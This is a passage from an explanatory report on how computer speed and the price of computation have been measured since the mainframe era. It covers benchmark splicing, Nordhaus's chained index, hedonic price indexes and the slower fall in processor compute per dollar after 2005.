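Averaging the ratios from several link machines reduces the error of relying on just one. Across Signal65's four laptops, the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.05 for multi-core scores and 0.88 for single-core scores, but all four laptops are from 2026. A link machine has to be new enough to run the newer benchmark, so its ratio may not accurately predict how a much older computer would have scored.

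A statistical model can use all the overlapping machines at once. The Shape of Code's *Relative performance of computers from the 1950s/60s/70s* combined 1,306 results from four measures of early computers' speed. Any two of the measures had about 20 percent of their machines in common. The model treats each result roughly as follows:

log(score) = overall average + effect of the machine + effect of the benchmark + error

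The model uses machines with results on two measures to estimate the difference between the measures' scales, then places every machine on a common scale. The combined scores agreed with the author's knowledge of which machines were faster, but he found no reliable way to calculate the scores' margins of error.

### One chip, four scores

The Ryzen 7 7700 has been through four versions of Geekbench, and its single-core scores show how little a number means without its version.

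| Geekbench version | Single-core scores found for the Ryzen 7 7700 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8,131 to 9,340 |
| 5 | 2,062 to 2,242 |
| 6 | 2,830 to 2,958 |
| 7 | 2,500 by definition |

Someone who ignored the versions would conclude that the chip lost three-quarters of its speed, regained some and then slowed again. The large drop after version 4 occurred mainly because Primate Labs gave version 5's reference machine a much lower score. As *Our Laptop Performance Tests* points out, such a score is useful only for comparisons. The version 7 figure is fixed because the chip is in the new reference machine, which ServeTheHome identifies as a Lenovo Legion computer.

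Scores also vary within a version. The uploaded Geekbench 4 results range from 8,131 (Geekbench, 2026) to 9,340, for the PC with the 62-nanosecond memory delay. Others are 8,452 (Geekbench, 2024) and 9,071 (Geekbench, 2025). Notebookcheck's *AMD Ryzen 7 7700* lists 8,753.

Much of the gap between the 9,340 and 8,452 results comes from memory. The faster PC's memory subscore is 44 percent higher, but its integer and floating-point subscores are only about 4 percent higher. Geekbench 5 has no memory subscore, so the gap between these PCs would be different in that version.

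The best data for joining the scales of two benchmark versions come from one computer that ran both. A PC scored 9,340 on Geekbench 4, and a result uploaded six minutes later, from a PC with the same processor and motherboard, shows 2,242 on Geekbench 5 (Geekbench, 2025). The two were probably the same machine, and the ratio of the scores is 0.24. Mui, in *AMD Ryzen 7 7700 Benchmark Reveals 5.3 GHz Clocks*, reported a score of 2,062 from before the chip's launch, when Geekbench 5 was the current version. Dividing that by 9,340 gives a ratio of 0.22, while dividing 2,242 by the lowest version 4 score gives 0.28. Pairing results carelessly can therefore change the conversion by 25 percent, even for the same chip.

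The link from version 6 to version 7 is less uncertain. The chip scored 2,958 on version 6.5 in a result on Geekbench, and Notebookcheck lists 2,830 on version 6.7.1. Dividing 2,500 by these scores gives 0.85 and 0.88, both within the range of Signal65's four laptops.

Encryption causes a less obvious error. On Geekbench 5, the Ryzen PC had subscores of 7,011 for encryption, 1,846 for integer work and 2,306 for floating-point work. With the version's weights, the composite is:

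0.05 × 7,011 + 0.65 × 1,846 + 0.30 × 2,306 = 2,242

Without encryption, and with the other two weights scaled up to total 100 percent, the score would be 1,991, so encryption adds about 13 percent on version 5. It probably added much less on version 4, where the chip's encryption subscore was only 27 percent above its integer subscore. Using this PC to convert version 4 scores to version 5 will therefore give somewhat too high a score to an older computer without fast encryption instructions.

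### How splicing errors add up

A comparison across several decades can need many links, and the errors multiply. If each of six links is off by 18 percent in the same direction, the total error is:

1.18⁶ ≈ 2.7

This error matters little next to a millionfold improvement. The true figure might be 370,000 or 2.7 million instead of 1 million, but over 40 years that would shift the logarithmic growth rate by only 0.025 a year, from about 0.35 to 0.32 or 0.37.

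The same error could badly distort a ten-year trend. Suppose speed grew at a logarithmic rate of 0.15 a year, which makes it about 4.5 times as high after ten years. A 2.7-fold error would make this look like a 12-fold or a 1.7-fold rise. The doubling time would appear to be 2.8 or 14 years instead of 4.6.

Six links in one decade would be unusual. A single link with an 18 percent error changes a ten-year growth rate by about 0.017 a year, which is tolerable for most purposes. Errors in different directions also partly cancel, so six independent errors, each typically about 18 percent, would typically produce a total error of about 1.5-fold rather than 2.7-fold.

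However, some errors are likely to be in the same direction. Benchmark makers add tasks that have recently become common, and chip designers add instructions to speed up those tasks. A recent link machine then does unusually well on the new version, and splicing uses its results to convert the scores of older machines, so part of that advantage raises their scores even though they never had the instructions. This makes the old machines look too fast and the improvement since then too small.

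### Calculating speed from specifications

Many early machines never ran a benchmark that anyone can still use. For these, researchers estimate speed from technical specifications. The roboticist Hans Moravec defined computing power as the amount of information a machine delivers per second. Nordhaus gives his formula as:

power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

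A word is the group of binary digits, or bits, that a processor handles as a unit. The numerator of the formula represents the information in one operation. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a computer does seven additions for every multiplication.

For example, a machine might have a memory size of 1,024, or 2¹⁰, and a word length of 32 bits. The numerator is then 6 + 10 + 16 = 32. If an addition takes 1 microsecond and a multiplication takes 9, the average time is (7 × 1 + 9) / 8 = 2 microseconds, and the power is 32 / 2 = 16 units per microsecond. Doubling the memory raises the power by only 3 percent, to 16.5, while halving the addition and multiplication times doubles it.

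The specifications in this formula are available for nearly every computer since 1940. Nordhaus could also estimate them for mechanical calculators, the abacus and arithmetic done by hand. But the formula leaves out many operations that modern computers perform, and it doesn't account for improvements in programming languages, operating systems or other software. Two computers with the same memory size, word length and arithmetic times get the same result, even if one runs real programs better.

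Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation published another formula in 1966. In the form that Nordhaus gives, it is:

power = 10⁶ × [(word length − 7) × memory] / [calculation time + input-output time]

Moravec's formula ignores input-output time, which is the time a machine spends reading data in and writing results out. This time mattered for business computers that handled large stacks of records. If a machine spends equal time on calculation and input-output, doubling its calculation speed cuts the total time by a quarter and raises the index by only a third.

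According to The Shape of Code, Knight's full model used about 30 characteristics of each machine, with weights based on measurements of scientific and commercial programs. That makes it a better guide than Moravec's formula to computers of the 1950s and 1960s. But the weights describe the programs of that period, so Knight's model, like Moravec's, doesn't measure how well a modern machine runs a web browser or a video call.

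The earliest estimates are the roughest. Many early calculators couldn't multiply, so Nordhaus assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition. For some machines, he had to treat the memory as a single word. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

### Testing a chained index

Nordhaus combined all of these methods in one index, which he used to calculate the price of computing since the 19th century. The index uses addition speed for the earliest machines, Knight's formula and instruction rates for the mainframe era, and benchmark programs for later computers. Arithmetic by hand scores 1, which roughly means adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplying them in 80 seconds. The VAX-11/780 scores about 150 million.

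An index assembled this way could be very inaccurate without anyone noticing, so Nordhaus tested it directly. A colleague, Ray Fair, ran a short program on a 1.7-gigahertz Dell computer, which did 1 trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds. With these times, Moravec's formula rated the computer 470 billion times as powerful as hand calculation. The chained index gave 410 billion, a difference of about 15 percent.

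That is remarkably close after a century and a half of links, but the test covers only addition and multiplication. By the measured times alone, weighted as in Moravec's formula, the Dell was roughly 50 billion times as fast as a person working by hand. The rest of the 470 billion comes from the formula's other terms, such as memory. The test is good evidence that the index hasn't drifted far for simple arithmetic, but weaker evidence about other kinds of work.

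Plummer's results offer another rough check. On Nordhaus's index, the Dell equals about 2,700 VAXes. Plummer's Pentium 4 scored about 2.5 million on Dhrystone, equivalent to about 1,400 VAXes. The two figures agree within a factor of two, which is about as close as one could expect from different machines and programs.

Nordhaus also compared modern benchmarks with each other, using performance per inflation-adjusted dollar. The first comparison covered 30 personal computers over 11 months in 1998 and 1999, with two benchmarks based on office programs. Performance per dollar grew 38 percent a year on SYSmark98 and 24 percent on WorldBench, both as logarithmic rates, even though the machines and prices were identical. The two benchmarks also ranked the machines in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.96 between the logarithms of their scores.

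The discrepancy appeared even in tests of the same program, such as Excel, and the benchmarks' publishers couldn't explain it. But 11 months is a short time to estimate a trend. The standard errors were 22 percentage points for SYSmark98 and 19 for WorldBench, so neither rate is precise. If the gap of 14 points persisted for ten years, the two indexes would differ by a factor of four.

The other comparisons were more reassuring. On seven machines, SPEC and WorldBench gave almost identical growth rates of 67 and 66 percent a year. Nordhaus then spliced several versions of WorldBench into one series for 1992 to 2002, which grew 52 percent a year, compared with 62 percent for his own index. The standard errors for these two rates were only 2 and 3 points.

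A gap of 10 points a year still makes a large difference over a decade. At 52 percent a year, performance per dollar rises about 180-fold in ten years, and at 62 percent it rises about 490-fold. The second figure is about 2.7 times the first, the same discrepancy that six links would produce if each were off by 18 percent. Some of the gap may exist because the two series used different machines. Both series support the claim that computing became much cheaper in the 1990s, but they differ too much to show whether progress sped up slightly from one decade to the next.

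### Tasks the old machine could not do

Even with perfect measurements, the size of the improvement would depend on which tasks count and how much weight each one gets, and people have changed what they do with computers. Economists call this the index-number problem.

Suppose a new machine does arithmetic 1,000 times as fast as an old one and processes images 100,000 times as fast. The old machine's owner spent 90 percent of its running time on arithmetic and 10 percent on images. The new machine would finish the same work in 0.9 / 1,000 + 0.1 / 100,000 of the time, so it is about 1,100 times as fast. The new machine's owner spends 10 percent of its running time on arithmetic and 90 percent on images. The old machine would need 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 100,000 times as long for that work, so the new machine is about 90,000 times as fast.

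Both answers are correct, the lower one for someone who still wants to do the old work and the higher one for someone who wants to do today's. Economists often compromise by taking the geometric mean of the two, which is 10,000 here.

If an old machine can't process images at all, an image-processing task has no running time on that machine and no price in the year being compared. In principle, an economist could instead use a reservation price, which is the lowest price at which nobody would buy the task. But there are no market data to estimate what a business in 1966 would have paid for a video call.

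Nordhaus describes an ideal index that would track the changing mix of tasks along with their prices, but he found almost no data on either. Chaining is a substitute in which each link uses tasks that were practical at the time, and new tasks enter the index once machines can do them. However, benchmark makers don't weight tasks by economic importance. SPEC's 2000 suite, for example, gave a nuclear physics simulation the same weight as other programs, though few families needed to run one.

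Nordhaus concluded that his index probably understates the fall in the price of computing. He argued that an index based only on addition would show almost the same fall, while an index based on today's tasks would show a larger fall because many of those tasks were impossible a century ago. This reasoning is sound for someone who wants today's tasks done, but it doesn't show that computer users became better off by the same factor, since nobody in 1966 was paying for those tasks.

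Newer software can also make a computer do more work for the same task. Tom's Hardware relayed a reader's observation that an Amiga 500 can still start up and open a word processor faster than most modern computers. Plummer's newest machine scored nearly 48,000 times as high as the Amiga on Dhrystone, but a modern computer has to load a much larger operating system and word processor.

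## How far the price of computing fell from the mainframe era to 2006

Nordhaus turned his index of computer speed into a price series by calculating an hourly cost for every machine, using the same rule for mainframes, personal computers and adding machines. Prices fall much more in his series than in official US statistics, mostly because the two measure the price of different things.

### The hourly cost of a machine

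A computer lasts for years, so economists spread its price over time by calculating its user cost, the yearly cost of owning it. The user cost consists of interest on the money tied up in the machine and the value the machine loses during the year. Nordhaus set the interest, after inflation, at 10 percent of the price and the loss of value at another 10 percent. He assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, or 40 hours a week for 50 weeks:

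capital cost per hour = price × (0.10 + 0.10) / 2,000

*The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, listed IBM's 7090 mainframe of 1959 at $3 million. By this formula, the mainframe cost $600,000 a year, or $300 an hour, while a $300 phone costs $60 a year, or 3 cents an hour.

In the 2002 data, operating costs added only about 8 percent to the capital cost of the IBM 7090. But the PDP-8 minicomputer cost roughly $40 an hour to operate and only $9 an hour in capital, in 1996 dollars. Purchase prices alone would make early small computers look much cheaper to use than they were.

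The price of a computation is the hourly cost of a machine divided by the number of computations it can perform in an hour. If every machine runs for the same number of hours, the 2,000-hour assumption has little effect on the trend, because a different number would change all the capital costs by the same proportion. The assumption matters more when comparing a shared machine with a personal one, because a mainframe could run day and night for many users, while a phone is idle most of the time.

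| Hours of use per year | Mainframe, per hour | Phone, per hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 for both | $300 | $0.03 | 10,000 |
| Mainframe 8,760, phone 2,000 | $68 | $0.03 | 2,300 |
| Mainframe 8,760, phone 365 (an hour a day) | $68 | $0.16 | 420 |
| Mainframe 8,760, phone 61 (ten minutes a day) | $68 | $0.99 | 70 |

The ratio in the last row is about 144 times smaller than in the first, which amounts to 8 percentage points a year over 60 years. Sharing the mainframe narrows the gap further. If 100 people used it, each would pay 68 cents for an hour of access, but would get only part of its speed while others were using it.

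Equal hours are still reasonable for pricing available speed, since a phone's owner pays partly to have it ready at any moment. The lower rows are better for pricing the computing people actually do.

The 10 percent annual loss of value is probably too low. Oliner (1993), in *Constant-Quality Price Change, Depreciation, and Retirement of Mainframe Computers*, found that IBM mainframes lost about 29 percent of their resale value for each year after the model's introduction. Little of this loss was due to wear. IBM charged the same maintenance fee for every unit of a model, so buyers didn't care how old a particular unit was. Owners retired these mainframes after about 6.5 years on average, when a 10 percent annual loss would have left them still worth half their original price.

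Personal computers lose value even faster. In *How Fast Do Personal Computers Depreciate?*, Dunn, Doms and colleagues estimated that a PC loses roughly half its remaining value each year. In *Why Do Computers Depreciate?*, Geske, Ramey and Shapiro attributed most of the loss to the falling cost of replacing the machine and almost none to physical deterioration.

With a 29 percent loss for the mainframe and 50 percent for the phone, the hourly costs become $585 and 9 cents, and the ratio falls from 10,000 to 6,500. An error of that size would change a 20-year trend by only about 2 percentage points a year. The 2002 version of the study gives the rate as 20 percent, which would raise every machine's capital cost by half, but using the same higher rate for every machine would barely affect the trend.

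### The fall in the price of a computation

Nordhaus found usable data on 253 devices. In his index, a person doing arithmetic by hand performs one computation per second, so a million computations would take 278 hours. In the 19th century that labor cost $458 in 2006 dollars. The table shows how many computations one 2006 dollar would buy at his median costs.

| Period | Computations per dollar |
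|---|---|
| By hand | 2,200 |
| Late 19th century | 6,800 |
| 1900–1939 | 11,000 |
| 1940–1949 | 39,000 |
| 1950–1959 | 1.3 million |
| 1960–1969 | 30 million |
| 1970–1979 | 1.7 billion |
| 1980–1989 | 21 billion |
| 1990–1999 | 48 trillion |
| 2000–2006 | 7,300 trillion |

The 1950s entry corrects an apparent misprint. The paper lists a median cost of $76.40 per million computations for that decade, but its growth rates and labor costs both imply about $0.76.

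The median cost of computing fell about 350,000-fold between the 1980s and 2000–2006. The typical machines of the two periods are roughly 19 years apart, so the cost halved about once a year. Between the 1960s and 2000–2006, it fell about 250 million-fold.

Medians are a crude way to measure a trend, because a few unusual machines can shift them. Nordhaus therefore also fitted a regression to 235 machines, with a trend that could change direction every ten years from 1945:

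ln(cost) = a + b × year + c₁ × (years since 1945) + c₂ × (years since 1955) + …

Each "years since" term is zero before its starting date. To find the trend for a given decade, one adds up all the coefficients that apply by then. For 1975–85, the sum is:

−0.006 − 0.445 + 0.026 + 0.062 + 0.147 = −0.216

This is a logarithmic decline of 21.6 percent a year. The next coefficient, −0.527, brings the rate for 1985–95 to 74.3 percent.

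| Period | Logarithmic decline per year | Ordinary decline per year | Time to halve | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 36% | 1.5 years | 91-fold |
| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 35% | 1.6 years | 70-fold |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 30% | 1.9 years | 38-fold |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 19% | 3.2 years | 8.7-fold |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 52% | 0.9 years | 1,700-fold |
| After 1995 | 60.8% | 46% | 1.1 years | 440-fold |

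The evidence is strong for the breaks in 1945 and 1985, whose coefficients are more than six times their standard errors. It is much weaker for a slowdown after 1995, where the coefficient is only 1.2 times its standard error, so the decline may not have slowed then.

### The slow 1970s

Nordhaus could not explain the slow period or date it firmly. He places it in the 1970s in his text but in 1975–85 in his regression. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) reports that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found slower growth in the 1970s and 1980s. They used data from John McCallum, also one of Nordhaus's sources, so their result is not fully independent of his.

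The mix of machines may explain part of the slowdown. In the 2002 data, the typical machine of 1980 was an early microcomputer that cost about one-twentieth as much as the typical mainframe of 1970 but was only about a third as fast.

Oliner compared several quality-adjusted price indexes for mainframes alone and found that prices fell fastest in the late 1970s and early 1980s, when Nordhaus's series showed its slowest decline. This suggests that the slowdown in Nordhaus's series came more from small, slow machines entering the data than from a pause in technical progress. If so, some of the rapid fall after 1985 could be due to microcomputers catching up.

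### Purchase price or rent, list price or street price

Many mainframe customers rented their machines. Gordon (1990), in *Computer Processors and Peripherals*, found that the purchase price of almost every model equaled 40 to 60 months' rent, with no clear trend over time. A $3 million mainframe would therefore have rented for $600,000 to $900,000 a year. The $600,000 user cost from Nordhaus's formula is at the bottom of that range, which is another sign that he assumed too little depreciation.

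Using rents instead of purchase prices hardly changes the trend. Gordon calculated one quality-adjusted index from purchase prices and another from rents in a different data set. Both fell about tenfold between 1954 and 1965.

List prices can mislead if sellers give large discounts. Sale prices were secret, so Oliner compared IBM's list prices with dealers' asking prices for used machines. He estimated that the tax credit, extra service and year of free maintenance that came with a new machine were worth about 15 percent of its list price. After allowing for this, he concluded that list prices were reasonably close to what customers paid until 1986. For models with the newest technology, quality-adjusted prices fell 19.9 percent a year from 1973 to 1981 based on list prices, and 22.0 percent a year based on secondhand prices.

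This is good evidence for IBM mainframes, but it may not apply to personal computers, which many competing shops and mail-order firms sold at different prices.

### Chip or whole machine

Pricing only the $218 processor instead of the whole $809 Dell computer has less effect on a long trend than on a single year's figure. The other $591 paid for things like drives, ports, software, assembly and the box. Nordhaus supposed that computation accounted for the whole price of a PDP-8 in 1965 but only a quarter of the price of a computer in 2005. Leaving out the other parts would then make the fall four times larger over 40 years:

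ln(4) / 40 ≈ 0.035

That is about 3.5 percentage points a year, enough to raise the decline from 45 percent to roughly 48 percent.

A price series should use the same kind of price throughout. If it starts with complete mainframes and ends with bare processors, part of the apparent fall comes from leaving out the rest of the computer. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, used processor prices to extend the record past 2006. They warned that their results are not directly comparable with Nordhaus's, because chip and system prices may diverge.

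### Consumer prices, the GDP deflator or wages

A consumer price index shows what a household gives up in other purchases to buy a computer. The GDP deflator, which Nordhaus used for his main series, covers everything an economy produces, including business equipment. The choice between them matters little for computers, because general prices change by only a few percent in most years.

Measuring the price of computing against wages instead of general prices makes more difference over long periods, because wages have risen faster. From 1850 to 2006, computation became 7.1 trillion times cheaper relative to prices in general and 73 trillion times cheaper relative to wages. This roughly tenfold gap comes from a small difference in annual rates, 19.1 and 20.6 percent, compounded over 156 years. Between the 1990s and 2000–2006, the difference was less than 2 percentage points a year.

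Nordhaus saw two advantages in using wages. They show the cost of a computer relative to the cost of a worker who could do the same calculation. They also avoid the circularity of using a general price index, which includes computer prices. But he used US wages, so the result doesn't show how many hours someone in a poorer country would have to work to buy a computer.

### How official indexes adjust for quality

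None of these choices comes close to explaining the gap with official statistics. The table shows the inflation-adjusted logarithmic declines that Nordhaus reported.

| Index | Period | Decline per year |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, price of computing | 1969–2005 | 50.7% |
| Nordhaus, price of computing | 1990–2002 | 57.5% |
| Official, computers and peripherals | 1969–2004 | 18.7% |
| Official, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 28.6% |
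| Official, semiconductors | 1990–2004 | 50.5% |
| Two academic studies of personal computers | 1989–99 and 1990–98 | 37–38% |

The paper's text gives the annual decline in the official computer price index over 1969–2004 as 23 percent instead of 18.7 percent, and gives academic estimates of 35 to 40 percent. Over 35 years, a continuously compounded decline of 50.7 percent a year makes computing about 51 million times cheaper, while a decline of 18.7 percent makes it about 700 times cheaper.

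According to Gordon, the US national accounts treated computer prices as constant for decades, until a revision in December 1985 introduced a computer price index going back to 1969.

The usual way to build a price index, the matched-model method, is to track the prices of identical models from one year to the next. It works well for products that change slowly. But suppose a manufacturer keeps selling an old computer for $2,000 and introduces one that is twice as fast at the same price. The old model's price hasn't changed, so a matched-model index shows no decline, even though buyers can get twice the speed for the same money.

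A hedonic price index deals with this by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. In a simple form, the regression is:

ln(price) = a + b × ln(speed) + c × ln(memory) + year effect

Economists measure the quality-adjusted price change by the year effect, which is the part of a price change that the features don't explain. Oliner's regression on IBM list prices put the exponent on speed, b, at about 0.76 and the exponent on memory, c, at about 0.20. If a new model has twice the speed of an old one and the same memory, its predicted price is 2^0.76, or about 1.69, times as high. If it sells at the old price, the quality-adjusted price has fallen 41 percent, while an index of speed alone would show a fall of 50 percent. If memory also doubles, the quality-adjusted fall is 49 percent.

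Gordon used this method to build a price index for mainframes and minicomputers from 1951 to 1984, which fell about 1,300-fold, or 21.8 percent a year. Nordhaus's rates for the same years imply a fall of more than 100,000-fold. Nordhaus's figure is adjusted for inflation and Gordon's is not, but general prices didn't rise nearly enough to account for the difference.

### Why the two methods disagree

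One reason is that the official index also covers printers, terminals and storage devices, which became cheaper more slowly than computers. Nordhaus estimated in 2002 that prices in this broader category fell about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than prices of computers alone between 1987 and 1998.

The official indexes also contained no direct measure of performance. An official regression for desktop computers, used from 1999 to 2003, included clock speed, memory, hard drive size and features such as a DVD drive or speakers, but no benchmark score. A new processor that did more work per clock cycle could therefore look no better than an old one.

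Nordhaus argued that component prices reveal the value of computing power only if they match what each component contributes to a buyer's use of the machine. Coyle and Hampton summarize his objection that hedonic regressions use a fixed list of features, even though the features that matter change over time and their values may not rise in a straight line.

*Econometric Estimates of Prices Indexes for Personal Computers in the 1990s* (Berndt, Griliches and Rappaport, 1993) found that quality-adjusted prices fell about 30 percent a year on average. Nordhaus also pointed to unstable results in the study's published version, where some features raised the price in one year and lowered it in another. The estimated price change for desktops in 1989–92 ranged from −9.7 to −36.6 percent a year, depending on how the researchers set up the regression.

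But people buy computers for more than speed. Nordhaus cites a survey by Paul Chwelos, whose respondents ranked performance first in 1999 but also valued compatibility, memory, network connections, standard components and the operating system. A speed index leaves out all of these except memory, which counts only so far as it affects measured speed. It also counts a doubling of speed as twice as much product, although buyers in Oliner's data paid only about 69 percent more for it. A hedonic index is in principle better for measuring how much real equipment businesses bought.

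This difference in what each index measures seems to explain much of the gap. The official semiconductor index fell 50.5 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, not far from Nordhaus's 57.5 percent for 1990–2002. Official statistics show a much smaller fall for complete computers, which also contain slower-changing parts such as cases and power supplies.

Part of the gap between Nordhaus's estimate and those in academic studies may come from mixing ordinary and logarithmic percentages. Chwelos reported that desktop prices fell about 35 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. If this is an ordinary percentage, it equals a logarithmic decline of 43 percent, or about 45 percent after adjusting for inflation. Nordhaus's table lists Chwelos's result as 37.2 percent, which looks like the ordinary rate with about 2 points of inflation added. The difference from Nordhaus's own figure would then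 be about 12 points a year instead of 20.

Nordhaus's series is better for claims about compute per dollar because it prices speed directly. The official index is better for claims about how much cheaper computers became as products, although its quality adjustments were probably too small. Coyle and Hampton cite David Byrne's estimate that roughly half of US investment in electronic equipment is measured with price indexes whose quality adjustments have little or no research behind them.

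### What complete computers have cost

The price of a complete computer fell far less than the price of a computation, and in some classes it rose. According to Gordon, the average mainframe sold in the United States cost $420,000 in 1955 and $968,000 in 1984, before adjusting for inflation. The average minicomputer fell from about $110,000 in 1965 to $58,000 in 1984, and the average microcomputer from $15,000 in 1975 to $3,690 in 1984.

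Buyers also moved to cheaper classes of computer. Customers in the United States bought 150 computers in 1955, all of them mainframes, and about 2.2 million in 1984, of which 96 percent were microcomputers. Gordon's sales figures imply that the average price across all classes fell from $420,000 to about $10,200, even though the average mainframe became more expensive.

The 2002 version of Nordhaus's study gives typical machines for each decade. Prices are in 1996 dollars, and speeds are relative to the VAX-11/780.

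| Year | Price of a typical machine | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | $2,020,000 | 0.0016 |
| 1960 | $1,290,000 | 0.019 |
| 1970 | $788,000 | 1.4 |
| 1980 | $40,900 | 0.5 |
| 1990 | $5,830 | 10 |
| 2000 | $2,110 | 1,560 |

The price of computing fell for different reasons in different decades. In the 1970s, the price of a typical machine fell 19-fold, and its speed also fell. In the 1990s, the price fell less than threefold, but the speed rose 156-fold.

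Personal computer prices show the same pattern over a longer period. The Shape of Code reports that Ernst Berndt, Ellen Dulberger and Neal Rappaport estimated that quality-adjusted prices fell by an average of 27 percent a year from 1976 to 1999, which compounds to a decline of about 1,400-fold. In a later paper, the average price buyers actually paid rose until 1991 and then fell, and by 2002 it was close to its 1976 level. Buyers received nearly all of the improvement as faster machines with more memory and storage rather than as lower prices.

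## The slower fall since 2005 in processors, and the faster one in AI chips

Nordhaus's series ends in 2006, shortly after processor makers lost their easiest way to make chips faster, raising the clock rate. Since then, compute per dollar has grown much more slowly for ordinary processors, though estimates of the slowdown differ widely. It has grown faster for AI chips.

### Why clock rates stalled

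For decades, each new generation of manufacturing shortened the smallest features on a chip by about 30 percent, so a transistor took up half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2020) reports that under a rule known as Dennard scaling, the smaller transistor could also run at a clock rate about 40 percent higher and needed only half the power. A chip of the same size could therefore hold twice as many transistors without using more power.

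This stopped working around 2004, when each transistor's power use stopped falling as fast as its area. If a new generation halves a transistor's area but cuts its power use by only 30 percent, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors and uses 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 times as much power, which turns into heat. Removing that heat requires expensive cooling, so manufacturers stopped raising clock rates. Flamm reports that Intel shipped nothing faster than 4 gigahertz until shortly before 2020. IBM reached 5.5 gigahertz in a 2012 mainframe with advanced cooling, but its next processors had lower clock rates.

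Transistors still got smaller and cheaper, and manufacturers used them to put several cores on each chip. Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much extra cores can speed up a single program:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p / n]

Here p is the share of the work that the program can divide among cores, and n is the number of cores. If p is 90 percent, eight cores make the program 4.7 times as fast and 64 cores make it 8.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

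Whether a benchmark timed one job or many at once made little difference to the price trend while processors had one core, but it made a large difference after 2005. Coyle and Hampton calculated price trends from both kinds of SPEC score. Between 2005 and 2015, the price of a unit of integer performance fell about fourfold on the speed measure, which times a single job, and about twelvefold on the rate measure, which runs many copies at once. The larger fall helped people running busy servers, but not those waiting for a single job that could not be split.

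### Geekbench score per dollar, 2006 to 2020

The research group AI Impacts took multi-core Geekbench 5 scores from Geekbench's chart, and processors' release dates and launch prices from Wikipedia and a similar site, WikiChip. It adjusted the prices for inflation using the consumer price index. For each year, it found the 95th percentile of score per dollar, a level that only the best-value 5 percent of chips exceeded. A trend fitted to those values rose about 16 percent a year, or eightfold over 14 years.

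The launch prices are a weak point because a script copied many of them from pages that volunteers edit, and because they don't reflect later discounts. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but not in a 95th percentile. A chip listed at half its true price looks like an exceptional bargain, and in a year with only 20 chips, one or two such errors could determine that year's value.

The early data are also thin. AI Impacts had data on at most two chips for each year before 2006, so its study can't show whether growth slowed when clock rates stalled. Geekbench 5 came out in 2019, so a chip from 2006 could get a score only if someone still had it in a working computer. The chips that survived may not be typical of what people bought in 2006.

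Using a single version of Geekbench avoids errors from splicing together scores from different versions. But Geekbench 6 would probably have shown even slower growth than Geekbench 5 did, because extra cores and fast encryption raise its scores less.

A straight line also fit the data about as well as a constant percentage rate. AI Impacts chose the constant rate because it is more common in the history of computing hardware. The choice affects any forecast based on the trend. A quantity that rises eightfold in 14 years along a straight line gains half its starting value every year, which is 50 percent growth in the first year but 7 percent in the last.

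Even with these problems, progress appears much slower than in earlier decades. Sandberg and Bostrom, whose results AI Impacts summarizes, found that between 1940 and 2008 MIPS per dollar grew tenfold every 5.6 years and FLOPS per dollar every 7.7 years, or 51 and 35 percent a year. Over 14 years, those rates would produce increases of about 320-fold and 66-fold, compared with eightfold for Geekbench. AI Impacts cautioned that the measures differ, so some of the gap may not be real, but a difference in benchmarks is unlikely to explain all of it.

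In an earlier check by the same group, Grace (2017) used scores from another benchmark, PassMark, and the theoretical speeds of graphics chips. She also found a slowdown: computing had been getting ten times cheaper about every four years, but a tenfold drop in price now took about twelve. Her sources for prices and speeds often contradicted each other, and she warned that such noise can hide several years of progress.

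### SPEC scores and chip prices, 2000 to 2022

Coyle and Hampton covered a longer period, so they could compare growth before and after the clock rate stalled. They spliced the 2000, 2006 and 2017 versions of SPEC CPU. They matched the processors with release prices from three websites, averaged the prices where the sites disagreed, and adjusted them for inflation with the GDP deflator. Their regressions allow the trend to change in 2005 and again in 2015.

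The paper prints the results as percentages, but they are base-10 logarithms multiplied by 100. The average of 19.5 for 2000–05, for example, means that each year's price was 10^(−0.195), or 0.64, times the previous year's, a fall of 36 percent. Reading 19.5 as an ordinary percentage would make the fall seem only about half as fast. The table shows the converted rates.

| SPEC measure | 2000–05 | 2005–15 | 2015–22 |
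|---|---|---|---|
| Integer, many copies at once (rate) | −44% | −22% | −11% |
| Integer, one job (speed) | −22% | −13% | −5% |
| Floating point, many copies at once (rate) | −45% | −21% | −9% |
| Floating point, one job (speed) | −30% | −17% | +15% |
| Average of the four | −36% | −19% | −3% |

Every measure shows a slowdown after 2005 and another after 2015, although for integer speed neither is statistically significant. The 3 percent average for 2015–22 depends heavily on floating-point speed, where the price of a unit of performance rose. On the other three measures, the price fell by an average of about 9 percent a year.

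Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from AI and scientific computing may have raised the price of chips that are good at floating-point work. They also mention the pandemic's chip shortages, but the slowdown began earlier. The sample may be another reason for the slowdown, since most SPEC results come from high-end servers, whose chips have many cores. Buyers pay for all of those cores, but a test that runs one job may use only some of them.

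From 2005 to 2022, the average of the four measures implies that compute per dollar grew about 14 percent a year. That is close to the 16 percent in the Geekbench study, even though the two studies used different benchmarks and mostly different machines.

### A faster estimate for Intel's desktop chips

In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) estimated that quality-adjusted prices of Intel's desktop processors fell 42 percent a year between 2009 and 2013, compared with 6 percent in the official US index for processors. For 2000 to 2013, their estimate was 44 percent a year. Their rate for 2005 to 2013 is more than double Coyle and Hampton's average, but their data end in 2013 and so don't cover what happened after 2015.

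The official index showed so little change because of how Intel set its list prices. The index was a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each chip over time and so misses the gain when a faster chip arrives at an old chip's price. This caused little error while Intel cut the prices of old chips whenever it released better ones, as it did for every desktop chip it introduced in 2000 and 2001. But only about 20 percent of the chips it introduced between 2010 and 2012 had a price cut within a year.

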